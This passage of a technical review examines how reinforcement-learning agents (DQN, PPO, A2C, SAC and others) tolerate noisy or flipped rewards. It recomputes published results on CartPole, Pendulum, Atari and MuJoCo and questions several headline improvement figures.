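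The noise scales in bsuite range from 0.1 to 10, compared with a reward of 1. PPO earns about 2.6 per step on HalfCheetah, so a test covering the same range relative to reward would run from σ = 0.26 to σ = 26.

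## Testing agents on flipped rewards in CartPole, Pendulum and Atari

The noise in bsuite leaves the average reward unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested noise that changes it, in experiments that they first released in 2018 and published at the AAAI conference in 2020. They trained eight agents on nine tasks, each time with true, perturbed and corrected rewards:

| Task | Agents | Noise | Training steps |
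|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Q-learning, SARSA, CEM, DQN, dueling DQN | +1 becomes −1 | 10,000 |
| Pendulum | DDPG, NAF | Symmetric, rand-one and rand-all, on 17 levels | 150,000 |
| Pong | PPO | Symmetric | 30 million |
| Air Raid, Alien, Carnival, Ms. Pac-Man, Phoenix, Seaquest | PPO | Symmetric and random | 50 million |

SARSA is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next. CEM, the cross-entropy method, tries many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Dueling DQN splits each Q-value into a value for the state and an advantage for the action. NAF adapts Q-learning to continuous actions. The paper abbreviates dueling DQN as "DDQN", which elsewhere usually means Double DQN.

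Most conditions had three seeds. The CartPole learning curves used ten, and the Pendulum curves used three according to one caption and six according to another.

### CartPole scores without correction

The uncorrected scores measure tolerance, because these agents had no help with the noise. The maximum is 200.

| Flip rate | Q-learning | SARSA | CEM | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
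| 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.2 | 98.1 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.3 | 134.9 | 144.4 | 28.8 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.7 | 56.6 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

Wang and colleagues show the clean results only as curves, but CartPole's maximum score of 200 lets us calculate a lower limit for how much performance DQN retained under noise. Random actions keep the pole up for about 22 steps. If clean DQN scored 200, then DQN trained at a flip rate of 0.1, which scored 187.2, retained (187.2 − 22) / (200 − 22), or 93 per cent, of the improvement over random actions. At a flip rate of 0.3, it retained 85 per cent. Both percentages are higher if clean DQN scored below 200.

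At a rate of 0.7, the perturbed reward favours dropping the pole quickly. An agent that always pushes the cart the same way drops it after about ten steps. Dueling DQN's score of 11.8 is close to that, which suggests it learned its training reward very well. Q-learning had the highest true score at this rate but did worst on the reward it was trained to maximise.

CEM is the only agent that collapsed at a flip rate of 0.3, where balancing is still the best policy. It ranks whole policies by their total reward, and flips can reverse that ranking early in training, when every episode is short. If one policy lasts 20 steps and another 40, the longer episode has the higher observed total more than 99.9 per cent of the time at a flip rate of 0.1, but only about 87 per cent of the time at 0.3. When the ranking is wrong, CEM keeps some bad policies and builds its next candidates from them.

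These scores also depend on how fast the agents learned. Wang and colleagues averaged the last 30 episodes. If these were training episodes, as the description suggests, DQN's average of 187 steps per episode covers about 5,600 of its 10,000 training steps. A drop from 187 to 173 may mean only that the agent took longer to learn to balance the pole.

### Pendulum and Atari scores without correction

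On Pendulum, DDPG trained with rand-one noise scored −1.03 at ω = 0.1, −1.23 at 0.3 and −8.76 at 0.7. These appear to be average rewards per step. On that scale, a pendulum that hangs motionless scores about −9.9. Rand-one noise at 0.7 replaces most rewards at each reward level with one fixed wrong value, so the agent was probably trained toward a different goal from the true one, as in CartPole.

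NAF trained with rand-all noise scored −4.48, −4.52 and −7.35. Each agent's scores come from a different type of noise, so we can't tell from them whether DDPG or NAF is more tolerant.

PPO's uncorrected Atari scores fell at much lower noise rates:

| Game | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835.1 | 538.2 | 495.2 |
| Carnival | 1,239.3 | 919.9 | 380.3 |
| Phoenix | 4,609.0 | 2,600.3 | 126.5 |
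| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709.1 | 1,109.6 | 491.6 |
| Seaquest | 849.2 | 408.7 | 0.0 |

PPO's score fell by 71 per cent on Alien and 26 per cent on Carnival as the noise level ω rose from 0.1 to 0.3. How much it lost between no noise and ω = 0.1 is unknown, because Wang and colleagues left the true-reward curves out of every Atari plot except Pong's to make the plots clearer.

Someone could fill this gap with the code released for *RL with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020), which includes a script for training on true rewards. According to its instructions, training one policy takes one or two days on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Clean runs for the five games with three seeds each would therefore take 15 to 30 days on one card, or two to four days on eight.

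### The surrogate reward

Wang and colleagues correct the noise by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate reward, whose average equals the true reward. With two reward levels, r₊ and r₋, the surrogate values are:

observed r₊ becomes [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

observed r₋ becomes [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

If the true rewards are 0 and 1 and noise flips each 30 per cent of the time, the correction changes an observed 1 to 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 and an observed 0 to −0.3 / 0.4 = −0.75. When the true reward is 1, the agent receives 1.75 with probability 0.7 and −0.75 with probability 0.3, which averages 1.225 − 0.225 = 1. When the true reward is 0, the probabilities swap and the average is 0.525 − 0.525 = 0.

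With more than two reward levels, the same requirement gives one equation per level. Together, these equations are C × (surrogate values) = (true values), so the surrogate values are the inverse of C times the true values. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these rewards still converges to the optimal Q-function in a finite task, as long as the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

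The price is a larger spread in individual rewards. The table gives the surrogate values for 0/1 rewards with equal flip rates, along with the standard deviation of the surrogate for a fixed true reward:

| Flip rate | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Standard deviation | 1/(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 4.97 | 100 |
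| 0.5 | undefined | undefined | – | – |
| 0.7 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.38 | 1.6 |

At a flip rate (ω) of 0.5, the observed reward gives no information about the true one, so no correction can recover it. Above 0.5, the problem gets easier again if the flip rate is known, because a reward that is wrong 90 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Good corrected scores at ω = 0.9 are therefore no more impressive than at ω = 0.1. A rate such as 0.45 would be a much harder test.

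The last column comes from a theorem about a simplified form of Q-learning. The corrected agent needs at most about 1/det(C)² times as much data as an agent with true rewards, where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. When two reward levels flip at the same rate e, the determinant is 1 − 2e. The bound can be very loose when there are more levels. For symmetric noise on Pendulum's 17 levels at ω = 0.3, the determinant is 0.4⁸, so the bound is more than two million times as much data, although the correction multiplies the variance of the observed reward by only 6.25.

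Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the variance by mixing the surrogate with the uncorrected reward, using a weight η. However, η is the weight on the uncorrected reward in the paper's formula but on the surrogate in its algorithm. The published curves use η = 1, which means full correction under the algorithm's definition.

### What the correction changes

With two reward levels, the surrogate is the observed reward multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. At a flip rate of 0.3, it is 2.5 times the observed reward, minus 0.75. Multiplying by 2.5 enlarges the noise as much as the differences between actions, so the correction doesn't make good actions easier to identify when all episodes have the same length. It can still help by restoring the original scale of the rewards, removing the constant that noise adds at every step, and restoring the order of the rewards if noise has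 reversed it.

In CartPole, the constant matters most. When flips go in only one direction, an observed −1 stays −1, while an observed +1 becomes 1.86 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 5.67 at 0.7. Each step is then worth 1 on average, which makes longer episodes easier to distinguish from shorter ones. In the comparison of 20 and 40 steps at a rate of 0.3, the longer episode has the higher total about 98 per cent of the time, up from 87 per cent. This would explain why CEM's score rose from 28.8 to 85.9 with a known matrix.

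### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

The confusion matrix is rarely known outside the laboratory, so Wang and colleagues also estimate it during training. For each state and action, the agent treats the reward level it has observed most often as the true one and counts how often the other levels appeared. If it has observed seven 1s and three 0s for the same state and action, it treats 1 as the true reward and estimates that noise changed it 30 per cent of the time. The estimated matrix pools these counts over all states and actions.

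The method requires a fixed true reward for each state and action. If an action truly gave a reward of 1 on 70 per cent of visits and 0 on the rest, the agent would observe the same mixture of rewards as if noise had flipped a fixed reward of 1 on 30 per cent of visits.

The method also needs repeated visits to the same state and action. In CartPole, Wang and colleagues grouped the states into 80 cells, so 10,000 steps give each pair of cell and action about 63 observations on average. An agent that keeps only recent observations can also track noise that changes over time. In a small test task, they changed the two flip rates three times within 70,000 steps, always between 0.1 and 0.3, and the estimates adjusted.

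The published rule cannot estimate flip rates above 0.5, because it treats the most common observed reward as the true one. With two levels, the more common one always makes up at least half of the observations. At a true rate of 0.7 in CartPole, most observed rewards are −1, so the rule would take −1 as the true reward. Yet DQN with an estimated matrix scored 189.3 at this rate, and Wang and colleagues plot estimates for true rates up to 0.9. Their implementation presumably used further information, such as which level the true reward was more likely to have. Checking the code for this would show whether the results can be cited as evidence about completely unknown noise.

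For Atari, where screens hardly ever repeat, Wang and colleagues treated 32 adjacent frames as a single state and kept the latest 1,000 such states. This makes true points hard to recognise. In a game where the agent scores on 2 per cent of its steps, about half of these groups contain a true point, but most rewards in the group are zero, so the majority vote is almost always zero. The estimate of how often noise deletes a true point therefore depends on a few unusual groups, which give it far less data than the estimate of how often noise adds a false one.

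### How much the correction recovered in CartPole and Pendulum

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy on CartPole, following Romoff and colleagues' idea of smoothing the rewards. They averaged rewards over a sequence of 100, which reduces the spread but can't repair a wrong average. DQN's scores separate the two effects:

| Flip rate | Uncorrected | Averaging only | Surrogate, known matrix | Surrogate, estimated matrix | Estimated matrix and averaging |
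|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 187.2 | 181.9 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 199.3 |
| 0.3 | 173.4 | 182.7 | 175.3 | 186.7 | 188.4 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 185.8 | 189.3 | 195.9 |

At a flip rate of 0.7, the rewards gave the agent the wrong goal, so averaging didn't help, but the surrogate reward restored almost the full score. At a flip rate of 0.3, the surrogate reward with a known confusion matrix added only 1.9 points, less than averaging did.

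Differences of about ten points in this table probably mean little. The known-matrix agent scored 10.5 points higher at a flip rate of 0.7 than at 0.3, although its surrogate rewards had more than twice the standard deviation. Across the five CartPole agents and three flip rates, scores were higher with the estimated matrix than with the known one in eight cases, lower in six and equal in one. Wang and colleagues suggest that added noise may help agents explore, but with three seeds, chance could also produce this pattern.

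On Pendulum, correction with a known matrix raised DDPG's score at ω = 0.7 from −8.76 to −1.09 and NAF's from −7.35 to −2.26. NAF's score at ω = 0.1 also rose, from −4.48 to −0.89, which is harder to explain because rand-all noise at this rate barely changes the order of the 17 levels. The surrogate turns an observed 0 into about 0.9 and an observed −16 into about −16.9, and such a change doesn't affect the best policy when all episodes are equally long. Either NAF's training is sensitive to this change, or one or more of the uncorrected runs failed for another reason.

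### The headline improvements of 84.6 and 80.8 per cent

Wang and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2020 paper that PPO's average score on five Atari games improved by 84.6 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent and by 80.8 per cent at 30 per cent. These gains are for an agent corrected with estimated matrices, relative to the uncorrected agent. An earlier abstract gave gains of 67.5 and 46.7 per cent.

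The second figure is the ratio of the summed scores, 10,079.9 / 5,576.7. The same calculation for the first gives 82.2 per cent instead of 84.6, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain. The changes in individual games vary widely:

| Game | Corrected score, ω = 0.1 | Change | Corrected score, ω = 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 2,844.1 | +55% | 1,542.9 | +187% |
| Carnival | 5,515.0 | +345% | 4,094.3 | +345% |
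| Phoenix | 5,668.8 | +23% | 2,589.1 | −0.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,294.5 | +34% | 1,591.2 | +43% |
| Seaquest | 2,333.9 | +175% | 262.4 | −36% |

Carnival accounts for 70 per cent of the total gain at ω = 0.3. Without it, the headline figure would fall from 80.8 to 28.5 per cent, and the recalculated figure at ω = 0.1 would fall from 82.2 to 46.0 per cent. The median gain was 55 per cent at ω = 0.1 and 43 per cent at ω = 0.3, so the correction helped in most games, though typically by less than the headline figure.

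Seaquest's score fell from 408.7 to 262.4 at ω = 0.3. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, but its own results contain a rough substitute. Under symmetric noise with a known matrix, the surrogate rewards at ω = 0.3 and ω = 0.7 have exactly the same distribution. A true 1, for example, gives 1.75 with probability 0.7 and −0.75 with probability 0.3 in both cases. If the noise was symmetric, the known-matrix agents at these two rates repeated the same experiment:

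| Game | Known matrix, ω = 0.3 | Known matrix, ω = 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,668.6 | 1,805.9 | +8% |
| Carnival | 4,220.1 | 4,088.9 | −3% |
| Phoenix | 4,171.6 | 4,970.4 | +19% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,470.3 | 1,447.8 | −2% |
| Seaquest | 727.8 | 492.5 | −32% |

This reading is uncertain because Wang and colleagues describe the noise behind these scores only as "symmetric & asymmetric", although the example command for Phoenix in their code selects the anti-identity matrix. If this reading is right, chance alone can change a Seaquest score by about a third, so the 36 per cent drop is weak evidence that the estimated correction does harm. The gains on Carnival are far too large to be explained by chance.

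### Why Pong is an easier test

Symmetric noise leaves Pong's zero rewards unchanged, so only about 30 per cent of its non-zero rewards are wrong at ω = 0.3. In a game with rewards of 0 and 1, the same noise also changes some 0s to 1s. If the agent scores on 2 per cent of its steps, about 95 per cent of the 1s it observes are false.

The spread of the total reward also differs. A two-minute game of Pong has 1,800 decisions but at most 41 scored points, and flips at a rate of 0.3 give the total a standard deviation of about 5.9. In a 0/1 game with the same number of decisions, the standard deviation would be about 19.4. A change of 10 in the true total shifts the average observed total by 4 in either game, so detecting it would take about 11 times as many episodes in the 0/1 game.

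Pong's symmetric noise also adds no constant reward per step, so it doesn't favour survival over scoring, as noise can in the 0/1 games. Noisy Pong is therefore a much easier test for a PPO agent than Seaquest at the same ω.

The Pong curves in the main paper cover only ω = 0.6 to 0.9, where losing earns a higher average reward than winning. Wang and colleagues report that the surrogate reward helps PPO reach the optimal policy at these rates. But the uncorrected agents' results there are a poor measure of noise tolerance, because an agent that learned from its rewards would try to miss the ball. The results for rates from 0.1 to 0.4, which do test tolerance, are in the appendix.

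The code's instructions list the anti-identity matrix as an option but don't give its size for Pong. Anyone repeating the test should first confirm that the matrix has three levels and leaves zero rewards unchanged. Running Pong with rand-all noise as well would show how much of the agent's apparent tolerance comes from those unchanged zeros.

### A later correction that needs no noise rates

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2021) avoids estimating the confusion matrix by using a "peer reward", which is the observed reward minus another observed reward drawn at random from all states and actions. Flips add the same constant to the average of both rewards, so the subtraction removes it. On average, the peer reward equals (1 − e₊ − e₋) times the difference between the true reward and the average true reward of the random draws.

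In a 0/1 game where 30 per cent of rewards are flipped and 2 per cent of the drawn rewards are true points, the peer reward averages 0.4 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.392 for a scoring step and −0.008 for an empty step, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 without the correction. It therefore removes nearly all of the false bonus for staying in the game, without needing to know the flip rates. It can't correct reversed rewards, because the proof assumes that the two flip rates, e₊ and e₋, add up to less than 1.

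The paper proves that the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², as it does for the surrogate reward. But the random draw adds variance, and subtracting a running average of all the observed rewards would remove the same constant with less noise.

With more than two reward levels, the proof assumes that the chance of misreporting a reward as a given level doesn't depend on the true level. Uniform replacement satisfies this condition, but Pong's symmetric noise doesn't, because a true 1 can become −1 while a true 0 can't.

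The proof also assumes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which isn't true in CartPole. Every true reward there is +1, so the observed reward and the random draw have the same average, and the peer reward averages 0 whether the pole stays up or falls. The paper's versions for DQN and policy-gradient agents multiply the subtracted draw by an adjustable weight, so the choice of weight matters a great deal in such tasks.

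## Testing agents under Gaussian and uniform noise in MuJoCo and Atari

Wang and colleagues' flips changed the average reward and sometimes the goal. Zero-mean Gaussian noise changes neither, so any drop in score comes from the variation in individual rewards. Two teams tested PPO with this noise on simulated robots, with seemingly contradictory results. Romoff and colleagues found in 2018 that PPO lost nearly all its performance on HalfCheetah at σ = 0.4. Chen and colleagues, in work first released in 2024, found that PPO kept about 94 per cent of its performance at σ = 2. Most of this difference probably comes from the scale of the rewards to which each team added the noise.

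### How a reward estimator works

Romoff and colleagues' remedy takes three steps:

1. The agent collects transitions with their noisy rewards.
2. A separate network, the reward estimator, learns to predict the observed reward of each transition by minimising the squared error.
3. Its prediction R̂ replaces the observed reward in the value function's target, which becomes R̂ + γV(s′).

Minimising the squared error moves the prediction towards the average reward of similar transitions, so zero-mean noise gradually cancels. If the agent leaves the three-square corridor 16 times and the noise has σ = 0.8, the average of those 16 rewards has an error of about 0.2. The estimator can't correct for noise that changes the average reward.

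An untrained estimator gives poor predictions, and some early runs diverged. Romoff and colleagues therefore started by mixing the predicted reward with the observed reward, then phased out the observed reward over the first fifth of training.

The estimator also needs the right inputs. It used only the state on Atari, but on MuJoCo it also needed the action and the next state because some rewards include a penalty for effort. When the estimator used only the state, PPO scored -99.9 on Reacher even without noise, far below random play's -43.1.

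The team trained A2C on Atari for 10 million steps with three seeds, and PPO on four MuJoCo tasks for 1 million steps with ten seeds. They compared the estimator with the plain agent and with an agent whose value network also learned to predict rewards but didn't use the predictions.

### The scores behind a gain of 262.7 per cent

On Atari, Romoff and colleagues report average gains of -8.7 per cent without noise, 12.6 per cent at σ = 0.1 and 262.7 per cent at σ = 0.2. They describe these as averages over five games, but the figures match an average over the six games in their detailed results. Each gain is

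(estimator's score − better baseline's score) / |better baseline's score − random score|

The percentage gains are calculated relative to the baseline's margin over random play, so they grow as noise shrinks that margin. On BeamRider at σ = 0.2, the better baseline scored 429 and random play 337, so an improvement of 1,256 points became a gain of 1,351 per cent. Without BeamRider, the average gain falls from 262.7 to 45 per cent. At σ = 0.3, Pong shows a gain of 1,883 per cent because the baseline was only 0.28 points above random play, but the agent with the estimator still lost its games by 15 points on average.

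Retained scores give a clearer picture. The table uses plain A2C on true rewards as the clean reference for both agents:

| Game | A2C, σ = 0.1 | A2C, σ = 0.2 | A2C, σ = 0.4 | With estimator, σ = 0.2 | With estimator, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 67% | 4% | 3% | 74% | 18% |
| Breakout | 88% | 45% | 2% | 95% | 83% |
| Pong | 68% | 20% | 1% | 34% | 1% |
| Q*bert | 73% | 32% | 6% | 90% | 63% |
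| Seaquest | 42% | 55% | 7% | 50% | 19% |
| Space Invaders | 82% | 57% | 15% | 88% | 68% |
| Average | 70% | 35% | 6% | 72% | 42% |

The estimator roughly doubled the noise that A2C could tolerate. With it, the agent retained about as much of its score at σ = 0.2 as plain A2C did at σ = 0.1, and slightly more at σ = 0.4 than plain A2C did at σ = 0.2. The scores are averages over all training episodes, so slow learning also lowers them. With three seeds, individual results are unreliable, as Seaquest's rise from 42 to 55 per cent suggests.

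The paper doesn't explain how the noise combined with reward clipping, but judging by the scores, the team almost certainly added the noise to rewards that were already clipped. If the code had taken the sign of the reward after adding the noise, every σ would have produced nearly the same result. If it hadn't clipped rewards at all, σ = 0.2 would hardly have mattered in Q*bert, where changing the colour of a cube earns 25 points.

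### Random replacement and deletion on Atari

Romoff and colleagues also replaced rewards with uniform draws from [-1, 1]. In this test, the noise rate ω is the probability of a replacement. On a step with a true reward of 0, this noise has a standard deviation of √(ω/3), which allows a comparison with Gaussian noise:

| Noise | Spread on a zero-reward step | A2C's average retained score |
|---|---|---|
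| Uniform, ω = 0.1 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 35% |
| Uniform, ω = 0.2 | 0.26 | 16% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 12% |
| Uniform, ω = 0.3 | 0.32 | 6% |

The damage closely tracks the spread of the noise, whatever its type. False rewards on steps that should give none therefore seem to do more harm than losing a few true ones.

The results for deleted rewards support this interpretation, because deletion adds no reward to steps that had none. A2C retained 77 per cent of its score with 30 per cent of rewards deleted, 56 per cent with half deleted and 21 per cent with three quarters deleted. Deleting half the rewards did less harm than replacing a tenth of them. The estimator's average gains under deletion were also smaller, ranging from 10 to 43 per cent.

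### PPO's collapse on MuJoCo in 2018

On MuJoCo, plain PPO's performance fell steeply at noise scales that look tiny:

| Task | PPO, σ = 0.1 | PPO, σ = 0.2 | PPO, σ = 0.4 | With estimator, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 75% | 37% | 8% | 50% |
| Hopper | 91% | 63% | 45% | 85% |
| Walker2d | 60% | 29% | 17% | 43% |
| Reacher | 71% | 57% | 38% | 48% |

These are retained scores relative to clean PPO. The estimator clearly helped, but the published gains again exaggerate how much. With 40 per cent of rewards replaced, the published gain on HalfCheetah was 2,044 per cent. It was this large because the formula divided by the gap between the better baseline and random play, which was only 33 points. The baseline scored -305, worse than random play's -272. The agent with the estimator scored 368, a retained score of 38 per cent.

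Without noise, PPO with the estimator scored about 8 per cent below the better baseline on average, but only about 2 per cent below plain PPO. The estimator's prediction errors may explain the loss. On Reacher at σ = 0.1, these errors were larger than the noise, although the estimator still raised the score.

Replacing rewards was again far more harmful than deleting them. On HalfCheetah, PPO retained 91 per cent of its score with 90 per cent of its rewards deleted, but only 34 per cent with 10 per cent replaced by draws from [-1, 1]. This is odd if the rewards had their usual size. PPO trained without noise scored 1,392 over 1,000 steps, or about 1.4 per step, so replacing one reward in ten with such draws should disturb training only slightly.

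Romoff and colleagues' error measurements suggest that their code rescaled the rewards before adding the noise, as PPO code often does. Deleting a reward changes it by its own size. When the team deleted 60 per cent of HalfCheetah's rewards, the average squared change was 0.003, so the average squared reward was about 0.003 / 0.6 = 0.005, and a typical reward was about 0.07. That is roughly a twentieth of what the agent's score implies. If the rewards were rescaled, σ = 0.1 would be about 2 on the original scale, and σ = 0.4 about 8. The paper doesn't mention rescaling, but the team released its code, so readers can check.

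### The distributional reward critic

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that also handles noise which changes the average reward. Their distributional reward critic (DRC) treats the problem as classification:

1. It divides the reward range into intervals and labels each observed reward with its interval.
2. A network learns to predict the probability of each label from the state, the action and the next state.
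3. The method takes the most probable interval as the true one.
4. It shifts the observed reward into that interval by a whole number of interval lengths, and the agent trains on the result.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, divided into ten equal intervals, and noise changes a reward of 3.9 to 7.9. If similar transitions mostly produced rewards between 3 and 4, DRC subtracts four interval lengths and recovers 3.9 exactly.

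A reward estimator learns the average reward, while DRC identifies the most common interval. DRC can therefore undo noise that reorders the averages, provided the true interval stays the most common. At ω = 0.7, only 30 per cent of rewards stay in their true interval. With 16 intervals, each wrong interval receives about 5 per cent on average, so the true one still stands out. With six, each wrong interval receives 14 per cent on average, and an uneven random matrix can push one of them above 30. On HalfCheetah, DRC scored 2,250 with 16 intervals and -3 with six.

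DRC's loss penalizes a large error up to twice as much as a small one. With ordinary cross-entropy instead, its average score on HalfCheetah fell from 2,127 to 852. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network trained with the ordinary loss overfits to the most common rewards and misses the rare good ones.

DRC has to know the number of intervals and the reward range. The general version, GDRC, estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals. Their loss rises with the number of intervals up to the true number and then levels off, and GDRC uses a vote to find that point. It estimates the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of rewards in the latest 20 batches. Using all past rewards lowered its noise-free HalfCheetah score from 2,698 to 1,668, because the many poor early rewards kept the estimated maximum too low. GDRC took 34 minutes per seed, compared with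 26 for plain PPO.

### How plain PPO did in the same tests

Chen and colleagues trained agents for 2 million steps, with 50 seeds for binned noise (their generalised confusion matrix) and 20 for Gaussian and uniform noise. The table gives plain PPO's scores. Those for Gaussian noise are averaged over σ = 1, 1.5 and 2, and those for uniform noise over replacement rates from 0.1 to 0.4. The random scores come from Romoff and colleagues, who used nearly the same versions of the tasks.

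| Task | Random play | Clean | Gaussian | Uniform, [-1, 1] | Uniform, full reward range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | -272 | 2,621 | 2,736 | 2,779 | 2,030 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 2,222 | 2,049 | 1,955 | 1,929 |
| Reacher | -43.1 | -4.9 | -10.1 | -7.7 | -31.4 |

On Hopper, PPO scored higher with noise than without. Under Gaussian noise, PPO retained 104 per cent of its score on HalfCheetah, 92 per cent on Walker2d and 86 per cent on Reacher. The HalfCheetah figure is an average, and the score fell from 3,097 at σ = 1 to 2,453 at σ = 2. This drop is nearly twice its standard error, so it may be real, and higher noise scales would probably have lowered the score further.

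Drawing false rewards from the full reward range hurt performance much more. The HalfCheetah score fell from 2,530 at ω = 0.1 to 1,511 at ω = 0.4, and the Reacher score reached -44.5, slightly below random play. The full range includes extreme rewards that a trained agent rarely meets, so each false reward can be very large.

Chen and colleagues describe their Gaussian noise and [-1, 1] draws as the same perturbations that Romoff and colleagues used. But if Romoff and colleagues added their noise to rescaled rewards, the perturbations differed in strength. On HalfCheetah, a draw from [-1, 1] would have been about 20 times milder in Chen and colleagues' tests. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues found the estimator about as good as plain PPO, since mild noise would have left little lost performance to recover.

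### Wins, ties and binned noise

Chen and colleagues count a method as tied if it scores at least 95 per cent of the winner's score. Under binned noise, DRC and GDRC each won or tied in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 or 12 for the best baseline, the reward estimator. Under Gaussian and uniform noise, GDRC won or tied in 10 of 12 settings and the estimator in 7.

By the same rule, plain PPO also gets 7 of 12, including all four tasks under Gaussian noise. A method can therefore win or tie often in tests where the noise barely lowers any method's score. GDRC's published averages for uniform noise also don't match its detailed results. On HalfCheetah with noise drawn from [-1, 1], the published average is 2,332, but the four detailed scores average 2,784.

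Binned noise was a harder test. These are retained scores on HalfCheetah with ten intervals, again using -272 for random play:

| Share of rewards moved, ω | PPO | Reward estimator | GDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 50% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 15% | 65% |

GDRC's advantage here is far larger than the variation between seeds. But Chen and colleagues designed it for this kind of noise, and its advantage under Gaussian noise was small or absent. A surrogate reward with the true matrix did worse than uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah in most settings.

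Chen and colleagues' Pendulum runs show that the damage from reward noise depends on how the errors are spread. At ω = 0.7, their DDPG agent scored -323 per 200-step episode, or about -1.6 per step. Wang and colleagues' DDPG agent scored -8.76 at the same nominal rate under rand-one noise, which changes all the altered rewards from one level to the same wrong level. Chen and colleagues spread the altered rewards over the other 16 levels, so better rewards mostly still had higher averages after the noise was added.

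### SAC and TD3 under Gaussian noise

Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether noise could improve training, but their results also measure tolerance. They added noise to a chosen share of training steps and, as usual, tested the agents without it. Each agent trained for 1 million steps, with five seeds for SAC and TD3 and ten for PPO. Their Gaussian noise had σ = 0.001, which is far too small to test tolerance, or σ = 1. The table shows the results with σ = 1 on every step:

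| Task | SAC, clean | SAC, noisy | TD3, clean | TD3, noisy | PPO, clean | PPO, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,515 | 10,623 | 10,124 | 9,203 | 1,686 | 1,810 |
| Hopper | 2,928 | 2,484 | 2,935 | 3,387 | 1,470 | 1,878 |
| Humanoid | 4,072 | 4,722 | 4,801 | 5,159 | 754 | 683 |
| Pusher | -23 | -24 | -30 | -39 | -58 | -64 |
| Walker2d | 4,767 | 4,599 | 4,016 | 3,914 | 1,806 | 2,405 |

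Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, SAC without noise had a standard deviation of 1,707 on HalfCheetah. TD3's drop on Pusher is the most likely to be real. It scored -39 with noise on every step and -41 with noise on half the steps, the latter about three standard errors below its score without noise. Pusher also has the smallest rewards in magnitude. TD3 received about -0.3 per step there, so the noise was more than three times as large as the reward. SAC's score on Pusher hardly changed.

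On HalfCheetah, σ = 1 is about a tenth of SAC's reward per step, so the table shows that SAC tolerates mild noise but not how much noise would make it fail.

A 2026 test seems to contradict this. In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, SAC did worse with noise on HalfCheetah and Ant and better on Hopper. The noise averaged 1 on the steps it affected, but it affected only one step in 50, so it added 0.02 to the average reward and had a standard deviation of about 0.14 per step. Khraishi and Okhrati's SAC agents showed no clear loss on HalfCheetah with seven times that standard deviation, so chance differences between runs could plausibly explain the drop.

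### Why σ = 0.2 can be worse than σ = 2

Over the 1,800 decisions of a two-minute game of Pong, noise with σ = 0.2 per decision adds up to a standard deviation of 0.2 × √1,800 ≈ 8.5 points in the total reward. This is more than a quarter of the gap between A2C trained without noise and random play, which was only about 31 points. On HalfCheetah, noise with σ = 2 adds up to a standard deviation of about 63 over a 1,000-step episode. This is only about 2 per cent of the 2,893-point gap between PPO trained without noise and random play, even though the noise per step is ten times larger than in Pong.

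Much of this difference comes from how often the environments give rewards. Nearly every noisy reward in HalfCheetah also contains useful information, while nearly all of those in Pong are pure noise.

Noise also does more harm when the policies an agent is comparing earn similar rewards. Early in training, a HalfCheetah agent has to distinguish running from flailing, and their rewards differ by almost 3 per step. Later it may have to distinguish a policy worth 2,700 from one worth 2,600, a difference of 0.1 per step. With σ = 2, the formula from the bandit test gives about 6,300 steps of each policy, more than one of Chen and colleagues' 4,000-step batches. Moderate noise may therefore prevent an agent's last improvements while leaving most of its score intact.

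### A common unit for noise

A fairer unit than σ would count how often a training run could tell good play from random play. The calculation starts with the gap per step:

δ = (clean score − random score) / steps per episode

Scores must be on the same scale as the rewards to which the experimenter adds noise. Under the bandit formula, one reliable comparison between the clean agent and a random one then takes 15.7 × (σ/δ)² steps of play from each. Dividing the number of training steps by this figure gives the number of comparisons that fit into the run.

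The table's 2018 rows come from Romoff and colleagues, the 2023 rows from Khraishi and Okhrati, and the 2025 rows from Chen and colleagues.

| Experiment | σ | σ/δ | Comparisons | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, HalfCheetah, 2023 | 1 | 0.10 | 6,100,000 | 111% |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 2025 | 2 | 0.69 | 267,000 | 94% |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 2023 | 1 | 0.51 | 244,000 | 106% |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 2018 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 44,000 | 75% |
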